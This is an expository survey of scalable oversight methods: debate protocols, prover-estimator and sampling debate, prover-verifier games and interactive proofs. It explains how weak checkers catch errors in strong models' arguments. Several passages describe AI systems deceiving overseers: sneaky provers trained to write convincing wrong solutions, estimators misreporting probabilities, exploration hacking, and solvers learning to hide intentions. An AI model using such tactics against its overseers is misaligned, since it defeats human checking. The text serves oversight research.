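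Writing out every step also removes most of the need for a debate. Barnes and Christiano note that if the debaters can do this, a model trained to imitate a human checker can read all the steps. For an argument of 1,024 steps, this now takes little compute. But the checker has to be very accurate. If it wrongly objected to 1% of correct steps, it would report about ten false alarms along with the one real error. The tests on mathematical proofs showed that even strong models often reject a faulty proof at the wrong step.

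### How much later theory has changed

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters can vouch for an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. Later work has concentrated on robustness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their prover-estimator protocol for robust arguments. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proved that sensitivity sets a lower bound on the work needed to find a false subclaim in any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box.

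In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the prover-estimator work, particularly for stating the problem precisely enough to prove things about it. But she did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, thought it should be for most people who knew of the problem. Barnes answered that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments.

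She sees two kinds of hope. One is that the problem rarely comes up. Her method for building obfuscated arguments may fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. Honest debaters may also usually have a short, robust argument, and she now suspects that those in her trials should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thinks there are clear exceptions, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. It may translate correctly but have no short argument that its translation of a given sentence is right.

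She also hopes for a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would recognise a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians have concepts that let them judge quickly whether a lemma is right, so they would probably notice a false step in the proof about testing for primes, but they have no similar way to judge intervals that might contain a factor. A protocol that detected this difference would let the judge trust some long, fragile arguments without checking them in full.

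Nobody has yet measured how common the problem is. Irving said in the same discussion that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it, and that he wanted more trials with people and datasets designed to expose it. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges and to require debate to produce the right answer very reliably. She thought that experiments which only look for a significant improvement over a baseline need so many examples that each one has to be cheap and shallow. Such examples leave little room for the long arguments in which a false step is hard to find.

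## Sensitivity: when a hidden false step can be caught

The flaw in an obfuscated argument with 1,024 leaves can be hard to find because a single false leaf can make the conclusion false. If the conclusion failed only when at least a quarter of the leaves were false, ten random checks would find a false leaf about 94% of the time. Two recent debate protocols therefore limit how sensitive a model's argument may be. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent can win without finding the false step. In the newer protocol of Li and colleagues, the opponent samples steps at random to find a false one, and the argument's sensitivity determines how long the search takes.

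### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover defends an answer, while the estimator, its opponent, only states probabilities. The prover begins by saying whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. Each round then has four steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
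2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The prover picks the subclaim that the next round will examine.

The score depends on whether the estimator contradicts itself. After the third step, a computer uses the estimator's probabilities to draw "true" or "false" at random for each subclaim, then applies the combining rule. On average, this gives the probability that the new numbers imply for the larger claim. Suppose the estimator first gave a code change a 40% chance of being safe, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%. On average, the prover gains half the round's stake from the estimator if it said 40% was too low, loses half the stake if it said 40% was too high, and scores nothing if it said "about right".

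After the last split, a human judges the leaf, and the verdict replaces the random draw. As in cross-examination, a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies any details the human needs.

The stakes rise each round. If they quadruple and the argument has three levels, the rounds are worth 4, 16 and 64 points, and the leaf is worth 256. The prover may also receive an opening reward of one point, with the same probability that the estimator gave to the prover's answer.

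### Why an untraceable flaw stops paying

Under earlier debate rules, an opponent had to identify the false step in an obfuscated argument and could only guess. The estimator only has to assign a probability that each step is false.

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048, the number from the factoring example, is prime. The standard primality test shows that this is false, so the estimator gives the claim a probability of 0%. Exactly one of the number's two prime factors lies below its square root. The prover divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into 100 intervals, each equally likely to contain that factor, and makes a separate subclaim for each interval that it contains no factor. One of these 100 subclaims is false, but neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, and its conditional probabilities reflect that exactly one is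 false. Together, these probabilities still imply 0% for the larger claim, so they are consistent.

The prover now has to pick an interval and say whether the 99% is too low or too high. If it says "too low", it gains 1% of the stake 99 times out of 100 and loses 99% of the stake the other time. The gains and losses cancel exactly, and they also cancel if it says "too high". Splitting the interval into 100 smaller ones doesn't help, because the estimator then gives each of those a 0.01% chance of containing the factor.

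The prover could gain points only if it could identify the interval that contains the factor. It could then pick that interval and claim that the 99% is too high, which would expose its own false step. The protocol therefore needs an estimator with all the prover's information, so the theory lets the estimator run the prover as part of its own calculations.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a code reviewer who can't find a bug but can tell from the structure of the code where bugs are likely. If the code fails in a way that neither model can trace, low probabilities are reasonable, and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is wrong. To raise them, the prover has to supply evidence, such as tests. The overseer can then reject badly supported code but may not learn what is wrong with it, whereas a debate that ends at a false leaf would show the programmers what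 to fix.

### What stability requires

The estimator may also deliberately report a false probability. Suppose the code change is safe and the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, but the estimator gives the change only a 40% chance of being safe. With the stakes above, this saves the estimator 0.6 points, because the prover receives the opening point 40% of the time instead of always.

The prover says that 40% is too low. If the estimator then gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, they imply that the change is safe, and it loses 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points. To avoid this, it has to understate the subclaims enough to imply 40% again. Suppose errors grow by at most a factor of four from the subclaims to the claim they support. An error of 60 percentage points in the larger claim then requires an error of at least 15 points in some subclaim, and the prover picks that one. After two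 more splits, the error is still at least 0.94 percentage points. The human finds the leaf true, and at a stake of 256 points the estimator loses at least 2.4. Wherever the estimator stops understating, its loss is at least four times what it gained.

This doesn't work if each claim has 99 subclaims that must all hold. The estimator can then assign a 60% probability to one of the 99 being false, without identifying which. Each subclaim's probability is off by only 0.6 percentage points, and after three splits the error is less than one in a million. At the leaf, the lie lowers the estimator's score by less than 0.0002 points.

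Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the larger claim by at most ρε. In the example, ρ was 4, and the stakes rose by the same factor.

The July 2026 version of their paper corrects the definition of error in a subclaim's probability, because the original definition led to a mistake in the main theorem. The original limited the error in each subclaim's conditional probability given the answers to earlier subclaims, while the corrected definition limits the error in its overall, or marginal, probability.

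For example, suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. Overturning it would take 17 errors among the 66, which would leave 49 supporting papers. If the estimator gives each of the 66 papers a 10% chance of being wrong and treats the errors as independent, the chance that 17 or more are wrong is less than one in a thousand. But the estimator could instead assign a 39% chance to a random 17 of the papers being wrong together. Each paper would still have a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would have a 39% chance of being false. The original definition did not cover such an estimator, because once one paper turns out to be wrong, the next has about a 25% chance of being wrong too. The corrected definition does cover it, so under that definition the error can grow by a factor of nearly four.

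### What completeness and soundness promise

Completeness applies to a prover that can build a stable argument and answer every subclaim in it correctly. Such a prover can guarantee itself at least the opening reward on average, however much computing power the estimator has. With the stakes above, the opening reward is one point per question.

Soundness applies to every prover, including one whose arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Some estimator with moderately more computing power can keep the prover's average reward from rising much above the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is right 70% of the time would get at most slightly more than 0.7 points per question. Telling the truth therefore earns a higher reward, and developers can use the prover's average reward to check how well training has worked.

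A dishonest prover doesn't benefit from unstable arguments, so stability matters for usefulness rather than safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* adds that the protocol returns no answer when stability fails, so it would be of little use if this happened for many questions.

The soundness proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not how to build one. It starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. It then repeatedly finds a test by which the prover could distinguish the estimates from the truth, and adjusts the estimates to remove that difference. A limited number of adjustments is enough, which keeps the estimator small. But each adjustment requires the true answers, which nobody has, so, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, nobody can run the procedure. Training would have to find such an estimator in another way.

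The estimator also has to represent a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The computation it needs grows at least as fast as 4 to the power of the number of subclaims, which is about a million for ten subclaims and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 99, so each split can have only a few subclaims. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists reducing this computation as an open problem. It also asks whether a better protocol could bring back counterarguments and cross-examination, which prover-estimator debate leaves out.

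A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post raised the problem of biased judges. If people tend to believe pleasant claims, the prover can choose pleasant subclaims, and the estimator loses whether it predicts the human's verdict or stays consistent. Irving replied that a systematic bias could corrupt even a full check of every leaf, and that debate only makes this check faster. He considers this a major open problem, particularly for AI safety research, where people want to believe that new methods work.

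### Measuring sensitivity

The largest factor by which errors can grow was already known as fractional block sensitivity in query complexity, the study of how many inputs an algorithm has to read to determine a function's value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

A block is a set of subclaims. It is sensitive if changing the answers to all its subclaims changes the answer to the larger claim. In the example with 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) defines plain block sensitivity as the greatest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. Here that number is three, because three blocks of 17 use 51 papers, leaving only 15.

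The fractional version allows blocks to overlap. It gives each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*_B of at least zero and makes the total weight as large as possible, provided that the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose goal and limits are all sums. Its solution describes the best way to hide an error, because a liar wants many different sets of false subclaims that would each overturn the conclusion, without any one subclaim appearing in too many of them.

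Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each subclaim *i* a nonnegative weight *t*ᵢ and minimizes the total weight, while requiring the weights in every sensitive block to add up to at least 1. The best way for an opponent to search is to pick subclaims at random in proportion to these weights, which gives it a good chance of finding at least one error in any set that could have overturned the conclusion.

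With 66 supporting papers, the dual gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the others zero. The weights of any 17 of the 66 then add up to 1, and the total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. The table compares this with other cases, and its last column shows the lowest chance that one draw finds a false subclaim if the larger claim is false.

| Rule and claimed answers | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance per draw |
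|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, all 99 said to support | 50 | 99/50 ≈ 2 | 51% |
| Majority of 99, 66 said to support | 17 | 66/17 ≈ 3.9 | 26% |
| Majority of 99, 50 said to support | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All *q* must hold | 1 | *q* | 1/*q* |

The majority cases use the same 99 papers and rule, so sensitivity depends on the answers as well as the rule. If a prover claims 50 supporting papers, its opponent must check all 50.

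The dual weights matter most when the subclaims are not equally important. Suppose a code change is safe if engineers can undo it quickly and at least two of three test suites pass. The coding model reports that engineers can undo the change quickly and that all three suites pass, which makes four subclaims. The smallest sensitive blocks are the undo subclaim and each pair of test suites. The dual gives a weight of 1 to the undo subclaim and 1/2 to each test suite, for a total of 2.5. The opponent should therefore check the undo subclaim 40% of the time and each test suite 20% of the time. It then has at least a 40% chance of finding a false subclaim if engineers can't undo the change quickly or if at least two suites fail.

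### Catching a lie by sampling

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the parties first agree on a combining rule and a limit ρ on sensitivity. In their example, an AI agent has to defend a statistical assumption in a social science paper it has written. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, each of them that a particular published paper is correct and supports the assumption, and states an answer to each one. If these answers don't lead to its answer on the larger claim, it loses at once. The opponent then calculates the sensitivity, and the prover also loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds ρ. Otherwise, the opponent draws a subclaim using the dual weights, and the prover has to defend it in the same way. After *d* levels, a human judges the final subclaim.

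The proof that this catches false answers goes one level at a time. Suppose the prover's answer to the current claim is false, and let *B* be the set of subclaims it got wrong. *B* can't be empty, for the same reason that a disputed leaf must exist. Correcting the answers in *B* makes every subclaim answer correct, which changes the result, so *B* is a sensitive block. The dual weights in *B* therefore total at least 1, and all the weights together total at most ρ, so the opponent draws a subclaim from *B* with probability at least 1/ρ. If it does, the prover has to defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. The chance of reaching a false leaf after *d* levels is therefore at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*.

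A tree with three levels and 99 subclaims per claim has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. Suppose each claim is true if most of its subclaims are, and the prover says each time that 66 of the 99 hold. The sensitivity is then below 4, and one debate has at least a 1/4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a false answer. Running 191 debates raises this to 95%, and each needs at most one human judgment. If all 99 subclaims must hold at every level, one debate's chance of catching a false answer is only 1 in 970,299. Reaching 95% would then take about 2.9 million debates, so checking every leaf would be less work.

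The opponent needs to understand the combining rule well enough to calculate the weights, but it doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. The rule also has to be right. If the prover lists 99 papers that favour its conclusion and omits 200 that don't, every subclaim may be true and the conclusion still false. Li and colleagues exclude this by assuming that people can easily tell whether the correct answers to the listed subclaims would settle the larger claim, though in a real literature review that may be the hardest part to check.

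A single prover can achieve something similar with cryptography. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a prover works through a computation that relies on many human judgments and predicts each one. It commits to all the predictions with a hash and proves that they lead to its answer. The overseer then checks a random sample of the predictions against real human judgments. If the answer can be wrong only when at least 1% of the predictions are wrong, a sample of 300 catches a wrong answer about 95% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that this robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, in which every judgment has equal weight. However, the prover has to fix the whole computation at the start, whereas debaters only have to work out the parts the debate reaches.

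### A limit on protocols that can only ask

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, the opponent and the judge together need at least 0.9ρ*ᵈ* human judgments to give the right answer at least 95% of the time. With three levels and a ρ of 4, the minimum is 58, so the 191 judgments in the example above are only a few times the minimum. With three levels and a ρ of 99, it is about 873,000. The limit holds even if the opponent is honest and can see the whole tree.

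The proof relies on the fact that if a checker looks at few leaves, there must be some sensitive block that it rarely looks at. Changing every answer in that block changes the conclusion from true to false, but the checker usually sees the same answers as before. It therefore usually gives the same verdict in both cases, and that verdict is wrong in one of them.

The proof assumes that the only way to learn what a person would say about a leaf is to ask, and that one answer reveals nothing about the others. Real judgments are often related. For example, a programmer who finds that the overnight jobs run an old library will suspect every other step that depends on it, and can check those steps next. The proof also requires every leaf to contain a different question, since otherwise one check could settle many leaves.

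The limit includes judgments the opponent predicts itself as well as those it gets from people. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the number of human judgments to one, but the models would still have to work through all 970,299 leaves.

Li and colleagues suggest two ways around the limit: using what the opponent knows about the subject, which their protocol ignores, or relaxing the black-box assumption. Relaxing similar assumptions in the theory of computation made protocols much more powerful, because they could use a program's code instead of only its outputs. But they think this is implausible for human judgment, because it would essentially require reading the code that implements it.

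### Average and worst-case guarantees

Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty on average over many questions. With the stakes used earlier, a prover that lies on one question in 10,000 may lose only 0.0001 points per question, which could easily go undetected in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which builds on this protocol, therefore relies on it only where a few wrong answers can do little damage, such as in an isolated data centre that developers reset regularly. The guarantee in Li and colleagues' protocol applies to each question separately. With ρ at 4 and three levels, every wrong answer has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing each debate, no matter how rarely the prover lies.

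The protocols also differ in whether the opponent's best strategy depends on the prover's. An estimator's probabilities only need to be indistinguishable from the truth to a particular prover, so they have to suit that prover. The theorem therefore describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds its best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. If the estimator falls behind, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee may also fail if the prover deliberately avoids trying strategies that training would reward, which the safety case sketch calls exploration hacking.

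In sampling debates, the opponent calculates its weights from the combining rule and the stated answers, in the same way for every prover. Telling the truth and following the rules is a dominant strategy for both models, meaning it is best whatever the other model does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but their paper is purely theoretical.

### The price: true arguments that depend on every step

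Both protocols limit true arguments as much as false ones, because a correct proof in which every step matters is just as sensitive as an obfuscated argument of the same shape. Splitting the proof differently doesn't change the chance of reaching a single false step. If the proof has 1,024 steps, a debate can split it in two ten times, with a sensitivity of 2 at each split, or into 32 parts twice, with a sensitivity of 32, and the chance is 1 in 1,024 either way. A proof in which every step matters therefore either exceeds the limit on sensitivity, and the prover loses, or takes at least as much work to check by debate as by reading every step.

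Barnes made a similar point in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. The definition of stability at that time was even stricter and required a claim's error to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. Barnes noted that this rules out any argument in which errors can add up, including ordinary proofs. The corrected definition allows errors to grow, but each increase makes the search longer.

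Brown-Cohen and Irving had hoped to make arguments stable by supporting each human judgment with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote, but that result used the earlier definition. Under the corrected one, extra evidence doesn't help when every subclaim must hold. Suppose a claim has 99 subclaims, with 99 pieces of evidence offered for each. If one subclaim is false, at least 50 of its 99 pieces must be wrong, but the opponent still has only a 1 in 99 chance of picking that subclaim. Its overall chance of finding a bad piece of evidence may be as low as 1 in 196, which is worse than without the vote. Voting protects against occasional human mistakes if the pieces of evidence are independent, but the protocol doesn't check that they are.

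Li and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that people should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong. This is a good reason to prefer robust arguments in social science, but it is less convincing for mathematics and software, where steps often have definite answers and one wrong character can break a program. A coding model can still use many tests to argue that a change is probably safe, but tests support a weaker conclusion than a proof would.

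Mathematicians know how to rewrite a problem so that one error spreads to a large share of the claims. Irving warned in the same discussion that this would produce stable arguments without making debate more useful, because an honest prover would not know the answers to the new claims. The theorems therefore also require that the prover can answer every subclaim it offers.

Nobody knows how many practical questions have arguments that are both stable and answerable. Jacob Pfau suggested testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different, correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about what makes a proof natural. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in that case.

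### A first trial with language models

Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with prover-estimator debate and reported the results in *When Debate Fails*, presented at a symposium of AAAI, an AI research association. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and estimator started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge, and a majority of several checks decided each leaf.

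Guan and Hou ran training for up to 100 rounds. After each round, they adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge's verdict. Every fifth round, they updated the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims on which the estimator was badly wrong and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers. They also penalized it for drifting too far from the original model.

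Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without clearly improving, and its accuracy stayed at about 60%. The prover behaved almost the same as the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days to complete 120 rounds. In one debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level even though it could read the passage.

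Guan and Hou conclude that models can't learn the behaviour the protocol rewards, and they consider the problem structural rather than a matter of scale, but the evidence doesn't establish this. All the models were small by current standards, and they struggled to split a claim sensibly or judge a statement about a text. The prover had barely changed during training, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a prover would do once it had learned to pursue the reward.

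The trial also didn't test obfuscation, as Guan and Hou acknowledge. They kept the trees shallow to save computing time, which removed the long chains of subclaims in which a flaw is hard to find. They didn't build arguments with a known hidden error or measure whether the prover tried to hide one. They propose first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then training the estimator on well-formed subclaims. They would test deep arguments with hidden flaws only once both models can learn.

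## Prover-verifier games: training answers to be checkable

The protocols described so far look for a false step in whatever argument a model offers. Developers can also train the model to write arguments in which a weak checker would notice a false step. Prover-verifier games do this with two models, a strong prover that writes the argument and a weak verifier that stands in for the overseer and decides whether to accept it.

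### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier says yes, even if the correct answer is no. Both therefore gain from good evidence when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier.

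If the verifier fixes its rule for accepting evidence before it sees the question, and the prover then responds to that rule, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If the prover chooses its strategy first, its best option is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would use any informative message to reject its false claims. If the verifier chooses after seeing the question, it can simply pick the right answer without learning to check anything. Prover-estimator debate uses a different order, in which the prover commits first.

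Anil and colleagues tested the game on 10-by-10-pixel images in red and blue, each containing one small plus sign. The verifier had to determine whether the plus was blue, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the blue plus. If there was no blue plus, it sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier learned to reject that patch.

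A verifier can do well in training for the wrong reason, for example by recognising a quirk in the messages that accompany false claims. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, and also searched directly for messages that would fool it. The verifier almost never accepted a false claim. A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover had no resistance to the same attacks.

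### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to written solutions of grade-school mathematics problems. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but the prover's initial training had used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. The problems all had known answers, and each model trained on a different half of them. Every round had three steps:

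1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained against this verifier by reinforcement learning. Its instructions told it to be either helpful, which meant writing correct solutions that the verifier would score highly, or sneaky, which meant writing incorrect ones that the verifier would score highly.
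3. The new solutions, including the successful deceptions, joined the verifier's training data for the next round.

Both models restarted from their original parameters each time, so only the verifier's training data changed between rounds. That data included the tricks that had fooled the previous verifier, so the sneaky prover had to find new ones.

To calculate the reward, Kirchner and colleagues had the prover write several solutions to one problem and subtracted the average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average received a reward of −1. A solution above the average received the difference if it suited the prover's role, and the negative of the difference if it didn't. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions with an average score of 2.

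| Verifier score | Correct? | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | No | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | No | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is correct, but it earns the helpful prover a penalty because the verifier rates it unconvincing. This departs from the theory, which requires every solution that suits the prover's role to earn more than every solution that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule closer to the theory, which gave a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't suit the role. It worked less well, apparently because the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Under the rule in the table, a small classifier could easily tell the two styles apart in the first round but did barely better than chance in the last.

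### Results from 2024

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover to get correct answers, with no verifier. This produced the most accurate model, but its solutions grew long, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible.

OpenAI researchers then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgments. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on solutions from less heavily trained models. But when the helpful prover was trained with a verifier, people judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly after each round. By the end, they did as well as on solutions from the original model, which got far fewer problems right. The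 prover learned to write clearer solutions by training with a small model, without human ratings of clarity, and the improvement carried over to people.

The sneaky prover's solutions also seemed to become harder for people to catch, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgments.

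The verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked it with new provers trained only to deceive. From the second round on, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack of up to 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth stayed vulnerable to some attacks for several rounds, though the attacks generally took longer to succeed.

Training ran into problems when the gap between the prover and the verifier was too wide or too narrow. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When the two were the same size, the verifier stopped becoming more robust, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues did not rule out that better settings would fix both problems. But if the verifier does need some minimum fraction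 of the prover's computing power, one weak enough to resemble a person may eventually be too weak to train the strongest models.

The problems were easy and their solutions fairly standard, even for 2024. The method also needs known answers during training, so it can only help with questions nobody can answer if a model trained on answerable questions still writes checkable solutions to unanswerable ones. Kirchner and colleagues did not test this.

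### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that the prover kept about half of that model's improvement. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model. This loss, called the legibility tax, gives developers a commercial reason not to use the method.

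Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax was larger than necessary because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. This would also avoid putting training pressure on the solver's reasoning, since that pressure might teach the solver to hide its intentions.

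Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver for correctness alone and left it unchanged. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, without changing the final answers. In its sneaky role, the translator saw the true answer and wrote a convincing case for a different one. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows their accuracy on 1,024 new grade-school problems.

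| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost none of the accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less reliable because the prover in that game could not reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of its low score. They also ran no test with people. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but nobody has measured whether a person can check them more accurately.

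Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, even if the reasoning is different. An overseer who finds a false step in the translation may therefore have found the translator's mistake rather than the solver's. That is enough to reject the explanation, but it may not help a programmer repair the original work. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator was supposed to keep those answers too. The translator's reward discouraged it from making wrong answers convincing, because a translation with an above-average score lost points if the solver's answer was wrong.

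### Why a score doesn't locate the error

The verifiers in both experiments gave one score to a whole solution. An overseer who sees a low score learns that something is wrong but not which claim is disputed.

In one of OpenAI's example problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly made Shawna 9 but then calculated 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, it wrote that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic there is right, and the only mistake is that it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three. A person who knew to look at that line could check it against the problem in seconds, but the verifier's score covers the whole solution and doesn't show which line is wrong.

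The errors did become more concentrated. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions separately. Across rounds, the score of each solution's worst portion stayed very low, while the average portion's score rose. Later solutions were mostly sound, with a flaw in one place that a stronger model could detect when given that part alone. Such solutions would be useful for teaching a verifier to find errors, but the verifier was trained only on whether the final answer was right.

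In the game with the plus signs, the prover did name a location. The verifier could see only part of the image, so the most useful thing the prover could send was where to look. A written solution could work similarly if the prover had to number its steps and list the earlier steps that each one used. The verifier would then score each step after reading only that step and the ones it relied on, and the overseer would start with the lowest-scoring step.

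Training such a verifier requires knowing which steps are false, which the final answers don't show. The sneaky prover could supply this by privately recording which step it changed. Developers could check the record by correcting that step, recalculating the rest, and seeing whether the right answer came out. They would also have to penalise the verifier for identifying the wrong step when it rejects a solution, since critics trained by debate learned to invent objections when only the verdict counted.

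This would teach the verifier to find errors that the prover inserted deliberately. In an obfuscated argument, the author doesn't know which step is false, so it can't record it. Step scores might still help if deliberate and unknowing errors look alike, but if the prover learned to spread the doubt evenly over a thousand steps, no step would have a low score.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

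In an interactive proof, the verifier looks for an error in the prover's claim by questioning the prover over several rounds. It usually picks its questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for the one that would expose the error.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trained models to do this. They show that a single message from prover to verifier can settle only problems in NP, while a longer exchange with an all-powerful prover can settle any problem in PSPACE, as debate can. They also prove that the match Anil and colleagues found between equilibria and reliable proofs fails when the models may use a wider range of strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day's game restores the match by judging the verifier on its worst error over all questions instead of its average error. Their experiments used simpler training methods than this theory calls for.

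One experiment asked whether two small networks of about ten points had the same pattern of connections. The verifier could pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. If the patterns differ, some points have no proper counterpart. If two points in ten have none, each random question has a 20% chance of exposing the difference, and eleven questions together have a 91% chance. Verifiers that could ask questions learned to answer almost perfectly, including some too weak to solve the problem alone. The one-message game gave no improvement, because the verifier could not choose a point to ask about.

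The other experiment is closer to code review. Hammond and Adam-Day took pairs of working Python programs and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug in one of each pair, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o then answered questions from a GPT-4o-mini verifier, which had to decide whether a program met its specification. Questioning raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier that had trained alone, but part of this advantage came from a badly trained baseline. When Hammond and Adam-Day included more of the true answers in the training, the lone verifier improved a great deal and the others changed little on average.

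These figures again describe verdicts. An overseer looking for the disputed claim needs to know how often the verifier's questions reach the changed line, and the inserted bugs would make this easy to measure.

A verifier can also keep questioning a model after training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that developers have mainly used prover-verifier games to train models. It contrasts these games with self-proving models, a method by Amit and colleagues in which a fixed verifier questions the model about every answer it gives in use. Any prover, however dishonest, should have only a small probability of fooling this verifier. But people have to write the verifier's procedure by hand, so the method only works for problems where they know what to ask.

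### One prover and many human judgments

Few people could write such a procedure for a question that depends on human judgment, such as whether every passage of a long contract is acceptable. *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) describes a protocol that handles some questions of this kind. A single prover commits to its predictions of human judgments, and the overseer checks a random sample. The protocol relies on ε-robustness, meaning that the result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the judgments are wrong. The definition accounts for the way one wrong judgment can change later questions.

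Some such condition is unavoidable. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol works for every computation that queries a black box. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the overseer has to check them all.

The prover hashes its record of questions and answers in a tree structure, so it can later reveal one entry and prove that the entry was in the record all along. The number of entries the overseer has to check depends only on ε. If ε is 1%, a sample of 300 entries is enough, whether reviewing a contract takes 10,000 judgments or ten million. Unlike in debate, the overseer doesn't need a second model that is honest and equally capable.

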